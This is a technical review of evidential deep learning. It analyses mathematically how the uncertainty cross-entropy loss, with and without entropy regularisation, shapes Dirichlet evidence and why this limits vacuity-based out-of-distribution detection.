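# Limits of the uncertainty cross-entropy loss for out-of-distribution detection with Dirichlet-based classifiers

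## Dirichlet-based classifiers and out-of-distribution detection

A Dirichlet-based classifier is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, rather than a single set as an ordinary classifier does. The centre of the distribution is used as the prediction, and its spread as a measure of how much support the prediction has. Both come from one forward pass (one run of the input through the network). Much of the literature calls these networks evidential models and the field evidential deep learning. They are often used for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs that do not come from the training distribution, such as a photograph of a cat in a stream of handwritten digits. Inputs that do come from it are in-distribution (ID).

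Many of these networks train on the uncertainty cross-entropy (UCE) loss. Cross-entropy, the usual penalty in classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. The UCE loss averages this penalty over the Dirichlet distribution the network predicts. It is computed on labelled training examples, none of which is OOD. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks*, trained a small evidence-predicting network on top of an existing classifier and found that training with the UCE loss alone tended to produce high evidence for both ID and OOD inputs. The lack of OOD training data is the obvious explanation, but the network's architecture and any terms added to the loss also matter, and separating these effects takes some care.

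### What a softmax output leaves out

An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. Suppose a network with two classes returns 0.5 for each. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) point out in their survey of the field, *Prior and Posterior Networks*, that this output has two possible explanations. The input may lie where the two classes overlap, so that even a perfect model would assign 0.5 to each, or the network may have no basis for choosing between them. The output doesn't show which explanation is correct.

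The first reading is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the labels. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) illustrates them with a fair coin and a picture of an unknown object. More flips would not make the next flip easier to predict, but more pictures of the object would make it easier to identify.

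In practice, a softmax network often gives an unfamiliar input probabilities far from fifty-fifty. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on the MNIST handwritten digits and gradually rotated an image of a 1. The network classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, both with quite high softmax probabilities. Softmax probabilities therefore don't show whether an input is familiar, even when they strongly favor one class.

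### Evidence, strength and vacuity

The Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. For C classes it has C positive parameters, α_1 to α_C, and its density at the list (p_1, …, p_C) is proportional to the product of the terms p_c^(α_c − 1). The sum of the parameters is the Dirichlet strength, S. The mean of the distribution gives class c the probability α_c/S, and the classifier uses this mean as its prediction. If S grows while the mean stays fixed, the distribution narrows around the mean.

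Suppose there are two classes. Dir(1, 1) is flat, so the probability of the first class is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Dir(50, 50) puts about 95% of its mass between 0.4 and 0.6. Both have a mean of 0.5 for each class, so a softmax output could not distinguish them. Dir(90, 10) has the same total concentration as Dir(50, 50) and is also narrow, but its mean gives the first class a probability of 0.9.

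| Distribution | Mean for class 1 | Standard deviation | Total evidence | Strength S | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Dir(50, 50) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 98 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Dir(90, 10) | 0.9 | 0.03 | 98 | 100 | 0.02 |

The last three columns are based on interpreting the parameters as counts. If we start with a uniform prior Dir(1, 1) over a coin's bias and observe 49 heads and 49 tails, Bayes' rule gives Dir(50, 50), because each observation adds one to the matching parameter. The evidence for class c is therefore e_c = α_c − 1, the total evidence is the sum over classes, and S equals the total evidence plus C. Vacuity is C/S, which equals 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates.

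Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes, where the evidence is 40 for the first class and 0 for the other nine. The first parameter is then 41 and the others are 1, so S is 50 and the vacuity, C/S, is 10/50 = 0.2. The predicted probability of the first class is 41/50 = 0.82. In subjective logic, the formal theory of opinions from which they took these definitions, the "belief" in a class is its evidence divided by S. Here the belief in the first class is 40/50 = 0.8, and beliefs and vacuity add up to one. This sum depends on the 1 added to the evidence in each parameter. In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) note that if a model sets α_c equal to e_c instead, C/S can exceed one and no longer has its standard meaning.

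Unlike the counts for a coin, which record actual flips, a neural network's count of 40 does not mean that the input appeared 40 times in the training data, or at all. It is a number that training led the network to output. Whether that number is low on unfamiliar inputs must be tested empirically, because it does not follow from the definitions.

The intended behaviour sometimes appears. Ulmer and colleagues trained an evidential model on the Iris data, which contains measurements of three species of flower, and examined its output at three points. Where two species overlap, the model put its density between those two classes. At a point far from all the data and roughly equidistant from the three clusters, it returned a nearly flat distribution, while fifty separately trained networks still favoured two of the species. The last point was also outside the data but closer to it, in a gap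 between two clusters and near a stray example of the third species. There the model concentrated on one species, with only some allowance for the others. These are only three points on a toy dataset, but they show that a point outside the data does not always get a flat distribution.

Vacuity is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in these models, while measures of aleatoric uncertainty use only the mean, for example its entropy or its largest entry. In the table, Dir(50, 50) and Dir(90, 10) have the same vacuity but differ in aleatoric uncertainty. The label "epistemic" is partly a convention. In the stricter usage that Ulmer and colleagues describe, epistemic uncertainty is about which network parameters are right, and a single trained network has only one setting of them. They call the spread of the Dirichlet distribution "distributional uncertainty". In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty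 Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) found no consensus on how to measure epistemic uncertainty, and list mutual information, variance and entropy among the alternatives to vacuity.

### The detection task

Jürgens and colleagues observe that OOD detection requires only relative uncertainty, meaning that an unfamiliar input must score higher than a familiar one. A network whose vacuity is 0.001 on every ID input and 0.002 on every OOD input is a perfect detector, even though both values indicate almost no uncertainty. Because C is fixed for a given model, ranking inputs by vacuity is equivalent to ranking them by total evidence in reverse order.

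The standard summary of such a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ID input. Suppose two OOD inputs have vacuities of 0.6 and 0.3, and three ID inputs have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The OOD input has the higher vacuity in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores give an AUROC of 50% on average. If the AUROC is below 50%, OOD inputs tend to get lower scores than ID inputs, and flipping the sign of the score would improve detection.

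AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are, which makes it easy to compare across tests but can make a detector look better than it is. Yu, Lou and Chen (2024) give an example in *Uncertainty-Aware Graph-Based Hyperspectral Image Classification*, using an image of the University of Pavia in which every pixel records many wavelengths of light. With "shadows" as the unseen class, an anomaly detector called TLRSR reached an AUROC of 93% but an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) below 12%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, so when few inputs are OOD, it can be low even if the detector flags only a small fraction of the familiar ones. An evidential network reached an AUROC of 98% and an AUPR of 93% on the same test.

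AUPR depends on which group counts as the positive class. Yu, Lou and Chen treat OOD inputs as positive, while Charpentier and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so their AUPR figures are not comparable. AUROC is the same either way, provided one also reverses the score.

To test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, researchers need inputs that are certainly unfamiliar to the network. They can take these from a different dataset, for example by training on digits and testing on letters or pictures of clothing. But two datasets can also differ in background, contrast or resolution, and a detector may pick up on those differences without using what the network has learned about the classes. The left-out-class test avoids this problem by removing one or more classes from the training data and using them as the OOD inputs. These inputs come from the same source as the training data and differ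 only in what they depict.

- Sensoy and colleagues trained on five classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, among them dogs and ships, and tested on the other five, among them cats and aeroplanes. For a fair comparison with other methods they scored the entropy of the mean prediction, so this early result says little about vacuity.
- Charpentier and colleagues used the test for tabular data, where no second dataset from the same domain was available. They removed the class "sky" from Segment, which has seven classes, and two of the eleven classes from Sensorless Drive.
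- Yu, Lou and Chen left out one class at a time, in four random configurations for each of three images, and averaged the results with weights for the number of OOD test pixels. Averaging matters here because some classes are much easier to spot than others.

Yu, Lou and Chen classify pixels as nodes of a graph, with links between similar pixels. The left-out pixels stay in the graph during training, so the network processes their features, although it never receives their labels. "Unseen" is therefore a weaker condition for graph models than for a classifier of separate photographs.

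### Where the loss came from

Sensoy and colleagues proposed three losses for an evidential model in 2018. One was the negative logarithm of the mean probability of the correct class, which ignores the spread of the Dirichlet. Another was the expected cross-entropy under the Dirichlet, now called UCE. They chose the third, the expected squared error, because in their trials the other two produced "excessively high belief masses" and less stable performance. They left a theoretical explanation to future work. They also added a penalty that pulls evidence for the wrong classes towards zero. This penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

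*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) still describes the expected squared error as the standard evidential loss, and the software library presented in *probly* (2026) implements that loss with the KL penalty and reports vacuity as epistemic uncertainty. The UCE loss is used in another branch of the field, which includes much of the work on graphs, and findings about it may not apply to squared error.

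A year later, *Uncertainty on Asynchronous Time Event Prediction* (Biloš, Charpentier and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the name "uncertainty cross-entropy", and later papers usually cite it for the loss. The paper aims to predict which event comes next in an irregular sequence, and how that prediction changes as time passes without an event. For example, a car closing in on another will probably overtake if the next event comes soon, but brake if it comes later. At some time gaps, the training data may contain many examples showing that two events are equally likely, while at others it contains no examples at all. Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the mean prediction, so it gives a model no reason to treat these cases differently. Biloš and colleagues therefore took the expectation of the cross-entropy over the whole predicted distribution.

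The paper that named the uncertainty cross-entropy loss warns that a model trained on it can still make confident predictions outside the observed data. So it adds a regulariser (an extra term in the training objective) that pushes the predicted distribution towards high uncertainty across the time interval. One of the paper's two models is also built to tend back to Dir(1, …, 1) far from the times at which it predicts events.

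Posterior Networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, brought the loss to general classification. The main alternative was Prior Networks, an earlier kind of Dirichlet-based classifier trained on examples of OOD data. Charpentier and colleagues thought it unrealistic to have such examples in advance. They also objected that the predicted parameters could take any value on inputs unlike those in training. They instead used the UCE loss with an entropy term that favours spread-out distributions. They gave this term a weight of only 10⁻⁵ and reported that the choice of weight had fairly little effect on the results.

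The bigger change was to compute evidence from an estimated density of the input's features, as Posterior Networks do, instead of taking it directly from the network's outputs. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu et al., 2024) calls the first approach a density parameterisation and the second a direct parameterisation.

### Two meanings of "UCE"

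The name UCE refers to two different objectives in the literature. Biloš and colleagues use it for the expected cross-entropy alone, as does Linlin Yu's group in both of its papers, one on hyperspectral images and one on graph networks. Charpentier and colleagues also use it this way and treat the entropy as a separate term. Shen and colleagues, however, use "UCE loss" for the whole objective of Posterior Networks, including the entropy term.

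Subtracting an entropy term from the loss can change its minimum, so a theorem about the minimum of one version may be false of the other. Differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous distributions, is highest for the flat Dirichlet, so the term somewhat favours wide distributions. From here on, *UCE loss* means the expected cross-entropy under the predicted Dirichlet, which equals ψ(S) − ψ(α_y), where y is the correct class and ψ is the digamma function. *Entropy-regularised UCE* means that loss minus λ times the differential entropy of the Dirichlet, whatever name the original paper used.

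## What the loss rewards on a single training example

The UCE loss on one training example depends only on the Dirichlet parameter of the correct class, α_y, and the strength S. We can therefore work out exactly which distributions the loss favours at that input without considering the network architecture or data.

### The formula

The Dirichlet density is the product of the terms p_c^(α_c − 1) divided by a constant B(α), chosen so that the density integrates to one. B(α) is the product of the Γ(α_c) divided by Γ(S), where Γ is the gamma function. The gamma function extends the factorial, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for positive whole numbers n.

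The expected logarithm of p_y follows from differentiating this constant. B(α) is the integral of the product of the p_c^(α_c − 1), and differentiating that product with respect to α_y multiplies it by log p_y. Dividing the result by B(α) gives the average of log p_y under the Dirichlet, which must therefore equal the derivative of log B(α) with respect to α_y. Writing ψ for the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ, this is ψ(α_y) − ψ(S). The loss is its negative:

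UCE = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y)

Biloš and colleagues print the closed form with its sign reversed, which would make the loss negative.

The digamma function satisfies ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x. When the parameters are whole numbers, applying this rule repeatedly turns the loss into the sum 1/α_y + 1/(α_y + 1) + … + 1/(S − 1). For example, if there are three classes and class 1 is correct, a network with no evidence outputs Dir(1, 1, 1), and the loss is 1/1 + 1/2 = 1.5. Ten units of evidence for the correct class give Dir(11, 1, 1) and a loss of 1/11 + 1/12, or 0.174. A hundred units reduce the loss to 0.020. Ten units for the wrong class give Dir(1, 11, 1) and a loss of 1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12, or 3.10.

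The loss is always positive and has no smallest value. With three classes and no evidence for the wrong ones, it is roughly 2/α_1, so ten times the evidence means about a tenth of the loss, however much evidence there already is. In their paper on hyperspectral images, Yu and colleagues prove for two classes that the loss is at least 1/(e_y + 1), where e_y is the evidence for the correct class, so it can approach zero only if e_y grows without limit. The evidence for the other class only has to become negligible relative to e_y, although the paper states that it must go to zero. For example, Dir(1001, 6) has five units of wrong evidence and a loss of only 0.006, and the loss keeps falling towards zero if the first parameter grows while those five units stay fixed.

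### Which way the evidence moves

Training follows the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The gradient is ψ′(S) − ψ′(α_y) for the correct class and ψ′(S) for every other class. Because ψ′ is positive and decreasing, and S is larger than α_y, the first expression is always negative and the second always positive. The loss therefore always falls with more evidence for the correct class and rises with more evidence for any other class.

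| Output (class 1 correct) | UCE loss | Gradient, class 1 | Gradient, each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | −1.25 | 0.395 |
| Dir(11, 1, 1) | 0.174 | −0.015 | 0.080 |
| Dir(101, 1, 1) | 0.020 | −0.0002 | 0.010 |
| Dir(1, 11, 1) | 3.10 | −1.56 | 0.080 |

The last row shows a confident mistake, with ten units of evidence for a wrong class. Adding a unit of evidence for the correct class lowers the loss much more than removing a unit of the wrong evidence, even though it increases the total evidence. Moving from Dir(1, 11, 1) to Dir(2, 11, 1) lowers the loss by 0.92, while moving to Dir(1, 10, 1) lowers it by 0.08.

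The network produces raw outputs, which an activation function turns into non-negative evidence, so the gradient on a raw output is the gradient in the table times the slope of the activation. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, analyzed the three common activations. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so its slope is zero wherever the raw output is negative. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and its slope approaches zero as the raw output becomes very negative. The slope of the exponential equals the evidence.

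All three slopes approach zero as evidence does. At Dir(1, 1, 1), the loss falls steeply as correct-class evidence increases, but almost none of that gradient reaches the weights. With an exponential activation and raw outputs of −3, each class has about 0.05 units of evidence and the gradient on the correct output is about −0.06, compared with −1.25 before it passes back through the activation. A training example can therefore stay at high vacuity even after the network has seen it many times. Pandey and Yu add a term that raises the correct-class evidence of such examples. This addresses accuracy on the training classes but does not directly constrain the network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

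The activation also changes how a network corrects the confident mistake in the table. With an exponential, the correct class receives almost no gradient because it has almost no evidence, while the wrong class has ten units of evidence and receives a gradient of 10 × 0.080 = 0.80. The network therefore corrects the mistake mainly by removing wrong evidence. With ReLU or softplus, the gradient on large wrong evidence stays small, roughly 1/S, which is one reason to add a separate penalty on wrong-class evidence.

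Pandey and Yu still see an advantage in UCE over the expected squared error, because UCE has no upper limit and severe errors can therefore carry more weight. The expected squared error never exceeds 2. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) found in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* that squared error gave lower test accuracy on MNIST than either of the logarithmic losses. The lack of an upper limit makes UCE attractive for learning the classes, but it has no bearing on whether the model assigns low evidence to out-of-distribution inputs.

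### Comparison with ordinary cross-entropy

Ordinary cross-entropy at the mean of the Dirichlet equals log S − log α_y, which is the UCE formula with logarithms in place of digammas. Biloš and colleagues note that UCE is never smaller than this value. This follows from Jensen's inequality, since the negative logarithm is convex and its average over a spread of probabilities is therefore at least its value at the average probability. UCE thus penalizes spread as well as a wrong mean.

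The size of that charge follows from the approximation ψ(t) ≈ log t − 1/(2t), which is good for large t. The difference between the two losses is then about

(1/α_y − 1/S)/2

or, with p for the mean probability of the correct class, (1 − p)/(2pS). If the mean stays fixed, the difference is inversely proportional to S. Dir(8, 1, 1) and Dir(80, 10, 10) both give the correct class 0.8, and ordinary cross-entropy is 0.2231 for both. UCE is 0.2361 for the first and 0.2244 for the second. Another tenfold increase in S lowers it only to 0.2233. More strength is always better, but the reward for it soon becomes tiny.

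This reward is largest where the prediction is worst. Doubling S from 10 to 20 at a fixed mean lowers the loss by 0.003 if the correct class has probability 0.9, and by 0.28 if it has probability 0.1. A broad distribution around a bad mean puts some of its mass on better predictions, but it also puts some on probabilities near zero, where the negative logarithm is very large, and this second effect outweighs the first.

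In the evidence-predicting network for graphs from Yu and colleagues, the mean is fixed because an existing classifier supplies the class probabilities and the added network learns only the total evidence. For every training node, including the misclassified ones, the UCE loss therefore falls whenever total evidence rises. The formula predicts the high evidence that they observed on ID nodes, but it does not by itself explain why OOD nodes received high evidence too.

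In a standard evidential model, where the mean can change, UCE rewards high evidence mainly because it raises the mean probability of the correct class. The parameters of the wrong classes never fall below 1, so this probability can approach 1 only if the correct class has very large evidence. Between Dir(11, 1, 1) and Dir(101, 1, 1), UCE falls by 0.155, and ordinary cross-entropy accounts for 0.147 of that. Switching to ordinary cross-entropy would therefore not stop evidence from growing. Pandey and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using cross-entropy at the Dirichlet mean and no penalty on wrong-class evidence. All of the test predictions had low vacuity.

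Biloš and colleagues compared UCE with ordinary cross-entropy, and UCE did better, but their tests don't isolate its effect. In the first test, they trained small networks on three clusters of points in a plane. Ordinary cross-entropy produced very large parameters, while UCE produced parameters that marked out the areas containing data. However, the UCE network was also trained with a penalty on the difference between S and the number of nearby training points, which the cross-entropy network lacked. That penalty directly trains the network to output a particular amount of evidence.

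A second, fairer test shifted the times of 10% of the events in a sequence and checked whether the model flagged them as anomalies. UCE with the paper's regulariser consistently beat cross-entropy with the same regulariser when distributional uncertainty was the score. Penalising spread can therefore help when combined with a term that limits confidence elsewhere. The test did not include UCE without the regulariser.

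### Replacing the expected loss with its value at the mean

The closeness of the two losses suggests using a simpler "plug-in" loss, which Hayta and colleagues examined in May 2026. A plug-in loss applies an ordinary loss to the mean of the Dirichlet, so the plug-in version of UCE is ordinary cross-entropy. For smooth losses such as squared error, they prove that the difference between the expected and plug-in versions is at most a constant times 1/(S + 1). The slope of cross-entropy becomes infinite as the correct class's probability approaches zero, so they treat it separately and bound the difference by 1/S + 1/α_y.

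| Output (class 1 correct) | UCE | Cross-entropy at the mean | Difference | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | 1.500 | 1.099 | 0.401 | 1.333 |
| Dir(11, 1, 1) | 0.174 | 0.167 | 0.007 | 0.168 |
| Dir(101, 1, 1) | 0.0197 | 0.0196 | 0.0001 | 0.0196 |
| Dir(1, 1001, 1) | 7.487 | 6.911 | 0.577 | 1.001 |

The bound is correct but loose, because it adds the sizes of two errors that mostly cancel each other. At Dir(101, 1, 1) it is about 200 times the actual difference. High strength alone does not guarantee a good approximation. In the last row, S is 1,003, but the difference stays above one half because the correct class has no evidence. Hayta and colleagues therefore require the correct class to have at least some fixed probability δ, which makes the bound (1 + 1/δ)/S.

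Their framework includes the ordinary softmax classifier. If each α_c is the exponential of a raw output, with no 1 added, the Dirichlet mean is exactly the softmax output. Adding the same number to every raw output then multiplies S by a constant and leaves the mean unchanged. Cross-entropy doesn't change either, so minimising it doesn't determine S. With the mean fixed, UCE is always lower for a larger S.

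The experiment used nine variants of a speech-recognition network, each trained five times on Google Speech Commands, a dataset of recorded single words in 30 classes. It tested selective prediction, where the model withholds its answer on the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores. The threshold for each model was set so that 99.9% of the answers given were correct, and the result was the share of all test recordings that the model answered correctly. A better uncertainty score withholds fewer correct answers.

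The paper's cleanest comparison is between two softmax-style models that differ only in their loss. With vacuity as the score, the model trained on ordinary cross-entropy was correct on 62.0% of recordings and the model trained on UCE on 50.8%. The two-standard-deviation intervals are wide (±17.1 and ±24.5 points), so the result does not prove that UCE is worse, but it gives no sign that averaging over the Dirichlet makes vacuity more useful. With the entropy of the mean prediction as the score, the same two models reached 88.4% and 87.8%.

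A KL penalty on wrong-class evidence had a much larger effect. Adding it raised the vacuity result from 62.0% to 80.4% for the cross-entropy softmax model, and from 47.1% to 81.6% for a standard evidential model trained on UCE. The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because only the models without it used weight decay, which favours small weights in general.

Hayta and colleagues conclude that plug-in losses closely match the originals. With vacuity, the plug-in version of the evidential model reached 83.6%, close to the 81.6% for UCE with the KL penalty. But the paper's settings list no such penalty for the plug-in model, and the corresponding UCE model without one reached only 47.1%. Two losses that nearly coincide at high evidence should not differ this much. Either small differences early in training have large effects, or the listed settings are wrong. In both cases,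 the close match between 83.6% and 81.6% only weakly supports the theorem.

All the test recordings contain words from the training classes, so the experiment measures how well vacuity separates correct from incorrect answers on familiar inputs. Hayta and colleagues name the lack of tests under distribution shift as a limitation.

### Random labels also earn unlimited evidence

So far the correct class has been certain. Now suppose an input's label is random, so that half of the training examples with this input have one label and half have the other. The right mean is then 0.5 for each class, and a lopsided output such as Dir(10, 1) has a high expected loss of 1.51. Among balanced outputs, the expected loss is 1.0 for Dir(1, 1), 0.719 for Dir(10, 10) and 0.696 for Dir(100, 100). As the evidence grows, the loss approaches but never reaches log 2, or 0.693, which is the unavoidable loss when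 predicting a fair coin.

Bayesian counting from Dir(1, 1) gives Dir(10, 10) after nine heads and nine tails. The expected UCE loss depends on the proportion of heads, not on the number of flips, so with an even split it is lower for Dir(100, 100) than for Dir(10, 10) after two flips as well as after eighteen. The evidence that minimises the loss is therefore not a count of observations, even for a training input.

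By the same approximation as before, if the mean matches the true label probabilities and all the parameters are fairly large, the expected loss exceeds its lower limit by about (C − 1)/(2S). Since vacuity is C/S, this excess is vacuity multiplied by (C − 1)/(2C), which for two classes is a quarter of the vacuity. Dir(10, 10) has a vacuity of 0.1 and an excess of 0.026. The loss in effect adds a small penalty for vacuity at each training input, whether the label there is certain or random. The effect of this penalty on the optimum over a whole population of inputs is a separate question.

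UCE only penalises spread in the predicted distribution. Using vacuity for OOD detection also requires the distribution to stay wide on unfamiliar inputs, and nothing in the training objective encourages this. The objective sums ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) over labelled training inputs, so two networks with identical outputs on those inputs have identical losses, even if one returns Dir(1, 1, 1) everywhere else and the other returns Dir(1000, 1, 1). Which of them training produces depends on how the network extrapolates evidence from the training inputs to the rest of the feature space.

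## Theory of the optimum with unlimited data

If a model has unlimited training data and can output any distribution at any input, training splits into a separate problem for each input x. Let η(x) be the true label distribution at x, so that η_c is the probability that x has label c. The best output at x minimizes the average loss over labels drawn from η(x). No real network meets these conditions, but the solution shows what training moves a network toward as it improves.

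### Collapse to a point without regularisation

For fixed class probabilities p, cross-entropy averaged over the labels is −Σ η_c log p_c, which reaches its minimum, the entropy of η, only at p = η. The UCE loss averages this quantity over the predicted distribution of p, so any probability placed away from η raises the loss. The optimum is therefore a point mass (Dirac delta) at η. A Dirichlet with finite parameters is never a point mass, so training can approach this optimum but not reach it, raising S without limit while the mean approaches η.

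*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that the collapse also happens with finite samples. By Jensen's inequality, replacing a predicted distribution with a point mass at its mean never raises the average of a convex loss. The result (Theorem 1) therefore covers squared error as well as cross-entropy. For a coin, the optimum is a point mass at the observed frequency of heads, however few tosses there have been. After one toss that lands heads, the optimum puts all its probability on the coin always landing heads. Bayesian updating from Dir(1, 1) gives Dir(2, 1) after the same toss, which leaves a probability of 1/4 that the coin favours tails.

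Jürgens and colleagues extended the theorem from a single coin to flexible networks that take features as input, and to models of continuous quantities and counts. They also trained small two-class networks on 1,000 examples, with 40 random initialisations. Without an entropy term, the average Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

### How λ sets the evidence

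Entropy-regularised UCE has a finite optimum, which Shen and colleagues worked out exactly. Let Q be the predicted distribution over lists p, and h(Q) its differential entropy, the average of −log Q(p) under Q. The objective at x is

E_Q[−Σ η_c log p_c] − λ h(Q)

Both terms are averages under Q, so they combine into

λ · E_Q[log Q(p) − log Π p_c^(η_c/λ)]

Apart from a normalising constant, the product Π p_c^(η_c/λ) is the density of a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + η_c/λ. The objective is therefore λ times the KL divergence from Q to that Dirichlet, plus a constant that does not depend on Q. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is

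Dir(1 + η(x)/λ)

The evidence for class c is η_c/λ. The label probabilities add up to one, so the total evidence is 1/λ and S is C + 1/λ at every input. With two classes and λ = 0.1, the optimal outputs are as follows, with the flat distribution for comparison.

| Input | Output | Total evidence | S | Vacuity | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label always class 1 | Dir(11, 1) | 10 | 12 | 0.17 | −1.49 |
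| Class 1 three times in four | Dir(8.5, 3.5) | 10 | 12 | 0.17 | −0.68 |
| Fair coin | Dir(6, 6) | 10 | 12 | 0.17 | −0.56 |
| No evidence (not an optimum) | Dir(1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Ambiguity in the labels changes how the evidence divides between the classes but not the total, so vacuity is the same for a fair coin and a biased one. Bengs and colleagues had argued that there is less reason to concentrate the prediction for a fair coin, which is true if one measures concentration by differential entropy.

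Sample size has no effect on the total either. Bayesian counting from a flat prior gives Dir(1 + Nη) after N labels in the proportions η, so the optimum looks like a posterior after 1/λ observations, regardless of the actual number. This happens because, as Bengs and colleagues pointed out, a Bayesian prior enters the calculation once and loses influence as data accumulate, whereas the entropy term enters once for every training example and so grows in proportion to the data.

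The target for total evidence is the same when the dataset is finite and has one label per input. If an input whose two labels are equally likely appears once, with label 1, a network that memorises its training set would output Dir(11, 1) there instead of Dir(6, 6). The mean is wrong, but S is 12 in both cases.

The entropy weight of 10⁻⁵ that Charpentier and colleagues used for Posterior Networks corresponds to 100,000 units of evidence at every ID input. A Posterior Network may not reach that target, because its evidence is a class count multiplied by a density, and the density must integrate to one over the feature space. A network that outputs evidence directly does not have this constraint.

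The weight λ also affects the prediction. If u is the vacuity at the optimum, the mean probability of class c is (1 − u)η_c + u/C, a mixture of the true label distribution and a uniform one. If the label is deterministic, the mean probability of the correct class is 11/12 at λ = 0.1 and 101/102 at λ = 0.01. The average entropy of the lists p, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty for a Dirichlet, is 0.25 and 0.05 respectively, although a deterministic label has no aleatoric uncertainty. Shen and colleagues conclude that neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty has its textbook meaning in these models, and the results of their experiments on sample size and λ are consistent with this.

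The formula does not cover every penalty in use. Sensoy and colleagues' KL term penalizes only wrong-class evidence, but Shen and colleagues' unified account treats it as a penalty on the whole Dirichlet. The difference is large when the label is certain, because the original penalty is zero if there is no wrong-class evidence, so correct-class evidence can still grow without limit. When the label is a fair coin flip, each class is wrong half the time, so the penalty always applies. With UCE and a penalty weight of 0.1, the best balanced output is about Dir(3.8, 3.8).

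Under this penalty, ambiguous inputs end up with much less evidence than clear ones. This may help explain why the penalty improved vacuity so much in Hayta and colleagues' speech-recognition test, which used vacuity to separate wrong answers from right ones on familiar inputs. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* treats the unlimited correct-class evidence as a defect and derives a variational objective to restrain it.

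### Three derivations of one objective

Shen and colleagues proved that entropy-regularised UCE, the variational loss and the reverse-KL Prior Network loss are the same objective when the Prior Network is trained without OOD data, although the three have different motivations.

The variational loss comes from Bayesian inference. It is the expected cross-entropy plus λ times the KL divergence of the predicted Dirichlet Q from a prior. The flat prior Dir(1, …, 1) has the constant density (C − 1)!, so the divergence from it is −h(Q) − log (C − 1)!. The first term is the entropy term of the uncertainty cross-entropy loss, and the second does not depend on the network, so the two losses are equivalent under this prior. Charpentier and colleagues noted this equivalence in 2020.

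The reverse-KL Prior Network, which Malinin and Gales proposed in 2019, has an explicit target for each training example. If the label is y, the target is a Dirichlet with parameter 1 + ν for class y and 1 for every other class, where ν is a large number chosen in advance. The loss is the KL divergence from the prediction Q to this target. The logarithm of the target density is ν log p_y plus a constant, so the loss equals

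ν · (UCE − h(Q)/ν) + constant

This equals ν times the entropy-regularised UCE loss with λ = 1/ν. Unlike entropy-regularised UCE, the original Prior Network loss also has a term that pulls predictions on OOD examples towards the flat Dirichlet.

The equivalence weakens one of the reasons for preferring Posterior Networks. Charpentier and colleagues criticised Prior Networks for needing an arbitrary target for the Dirichlet parameters on ID data, but choosing an entropy weight also sets such a target. Prior Networks typically set ν to 100 or 1,000, while a weight of 10⁻⁵ is equivalent to setting it to 100,000. The two methods differ substantively in their density parameterisation but not in their loss.

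However, the optimum for ambiguous inputs depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The earlier Prior Network uses forward KL, which swaps the roles of prediction and target. With ν = 10 and a fair coin, half the training examples have the target Dir(11, 1) and half have Dir(1, 11). Reverse KL combines them into Dir(6, 6). Forward KL fits one Dirichlet to both peaks, and the best fit is about Dir(0.42, 0.42), with most of its probability near the two extremes. Its strength of 0.83 is lower than the flat distribution's strength of 2, so a familiar but ambiguous input would look less familiar than one with no evidence.

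### The dispute over point masses

Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for a loss that represents epistemic uncertainty properly. First, as the sample grows, the expected uncertainty of the optimal prediction should never rise, and should fall at some point. Second, with unlimited data, the prediction should converge to a point mass at the true label distribution. UCE fails the first requirement because its optimum has no uncertainty at any sample size, so the uncertainty never falls.

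Two further theorems concern the entropy term. Theorem 2 states that if λ is too large, the prediction doesn't converge to a point mass. Theorem 3 states that if λ is too small, the optimum is a point mass at every sample size, as it is with no entropy term.

Shen and colleagues object that both proofs set the entropy of a point mass to 0, when its differential entropy is minus infinity. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has differential entropy log w, which falls without limit as the interval shrinks. For any positive λ, subtracting λ times the entropy therefore adds an infinite penalty to a point mass, so Theorem 3's conclusion cannot hold. Theorem 2's conclusion holds in a stronger form, since Dir(1 + η/λ) is not a point mass for any positive λ.

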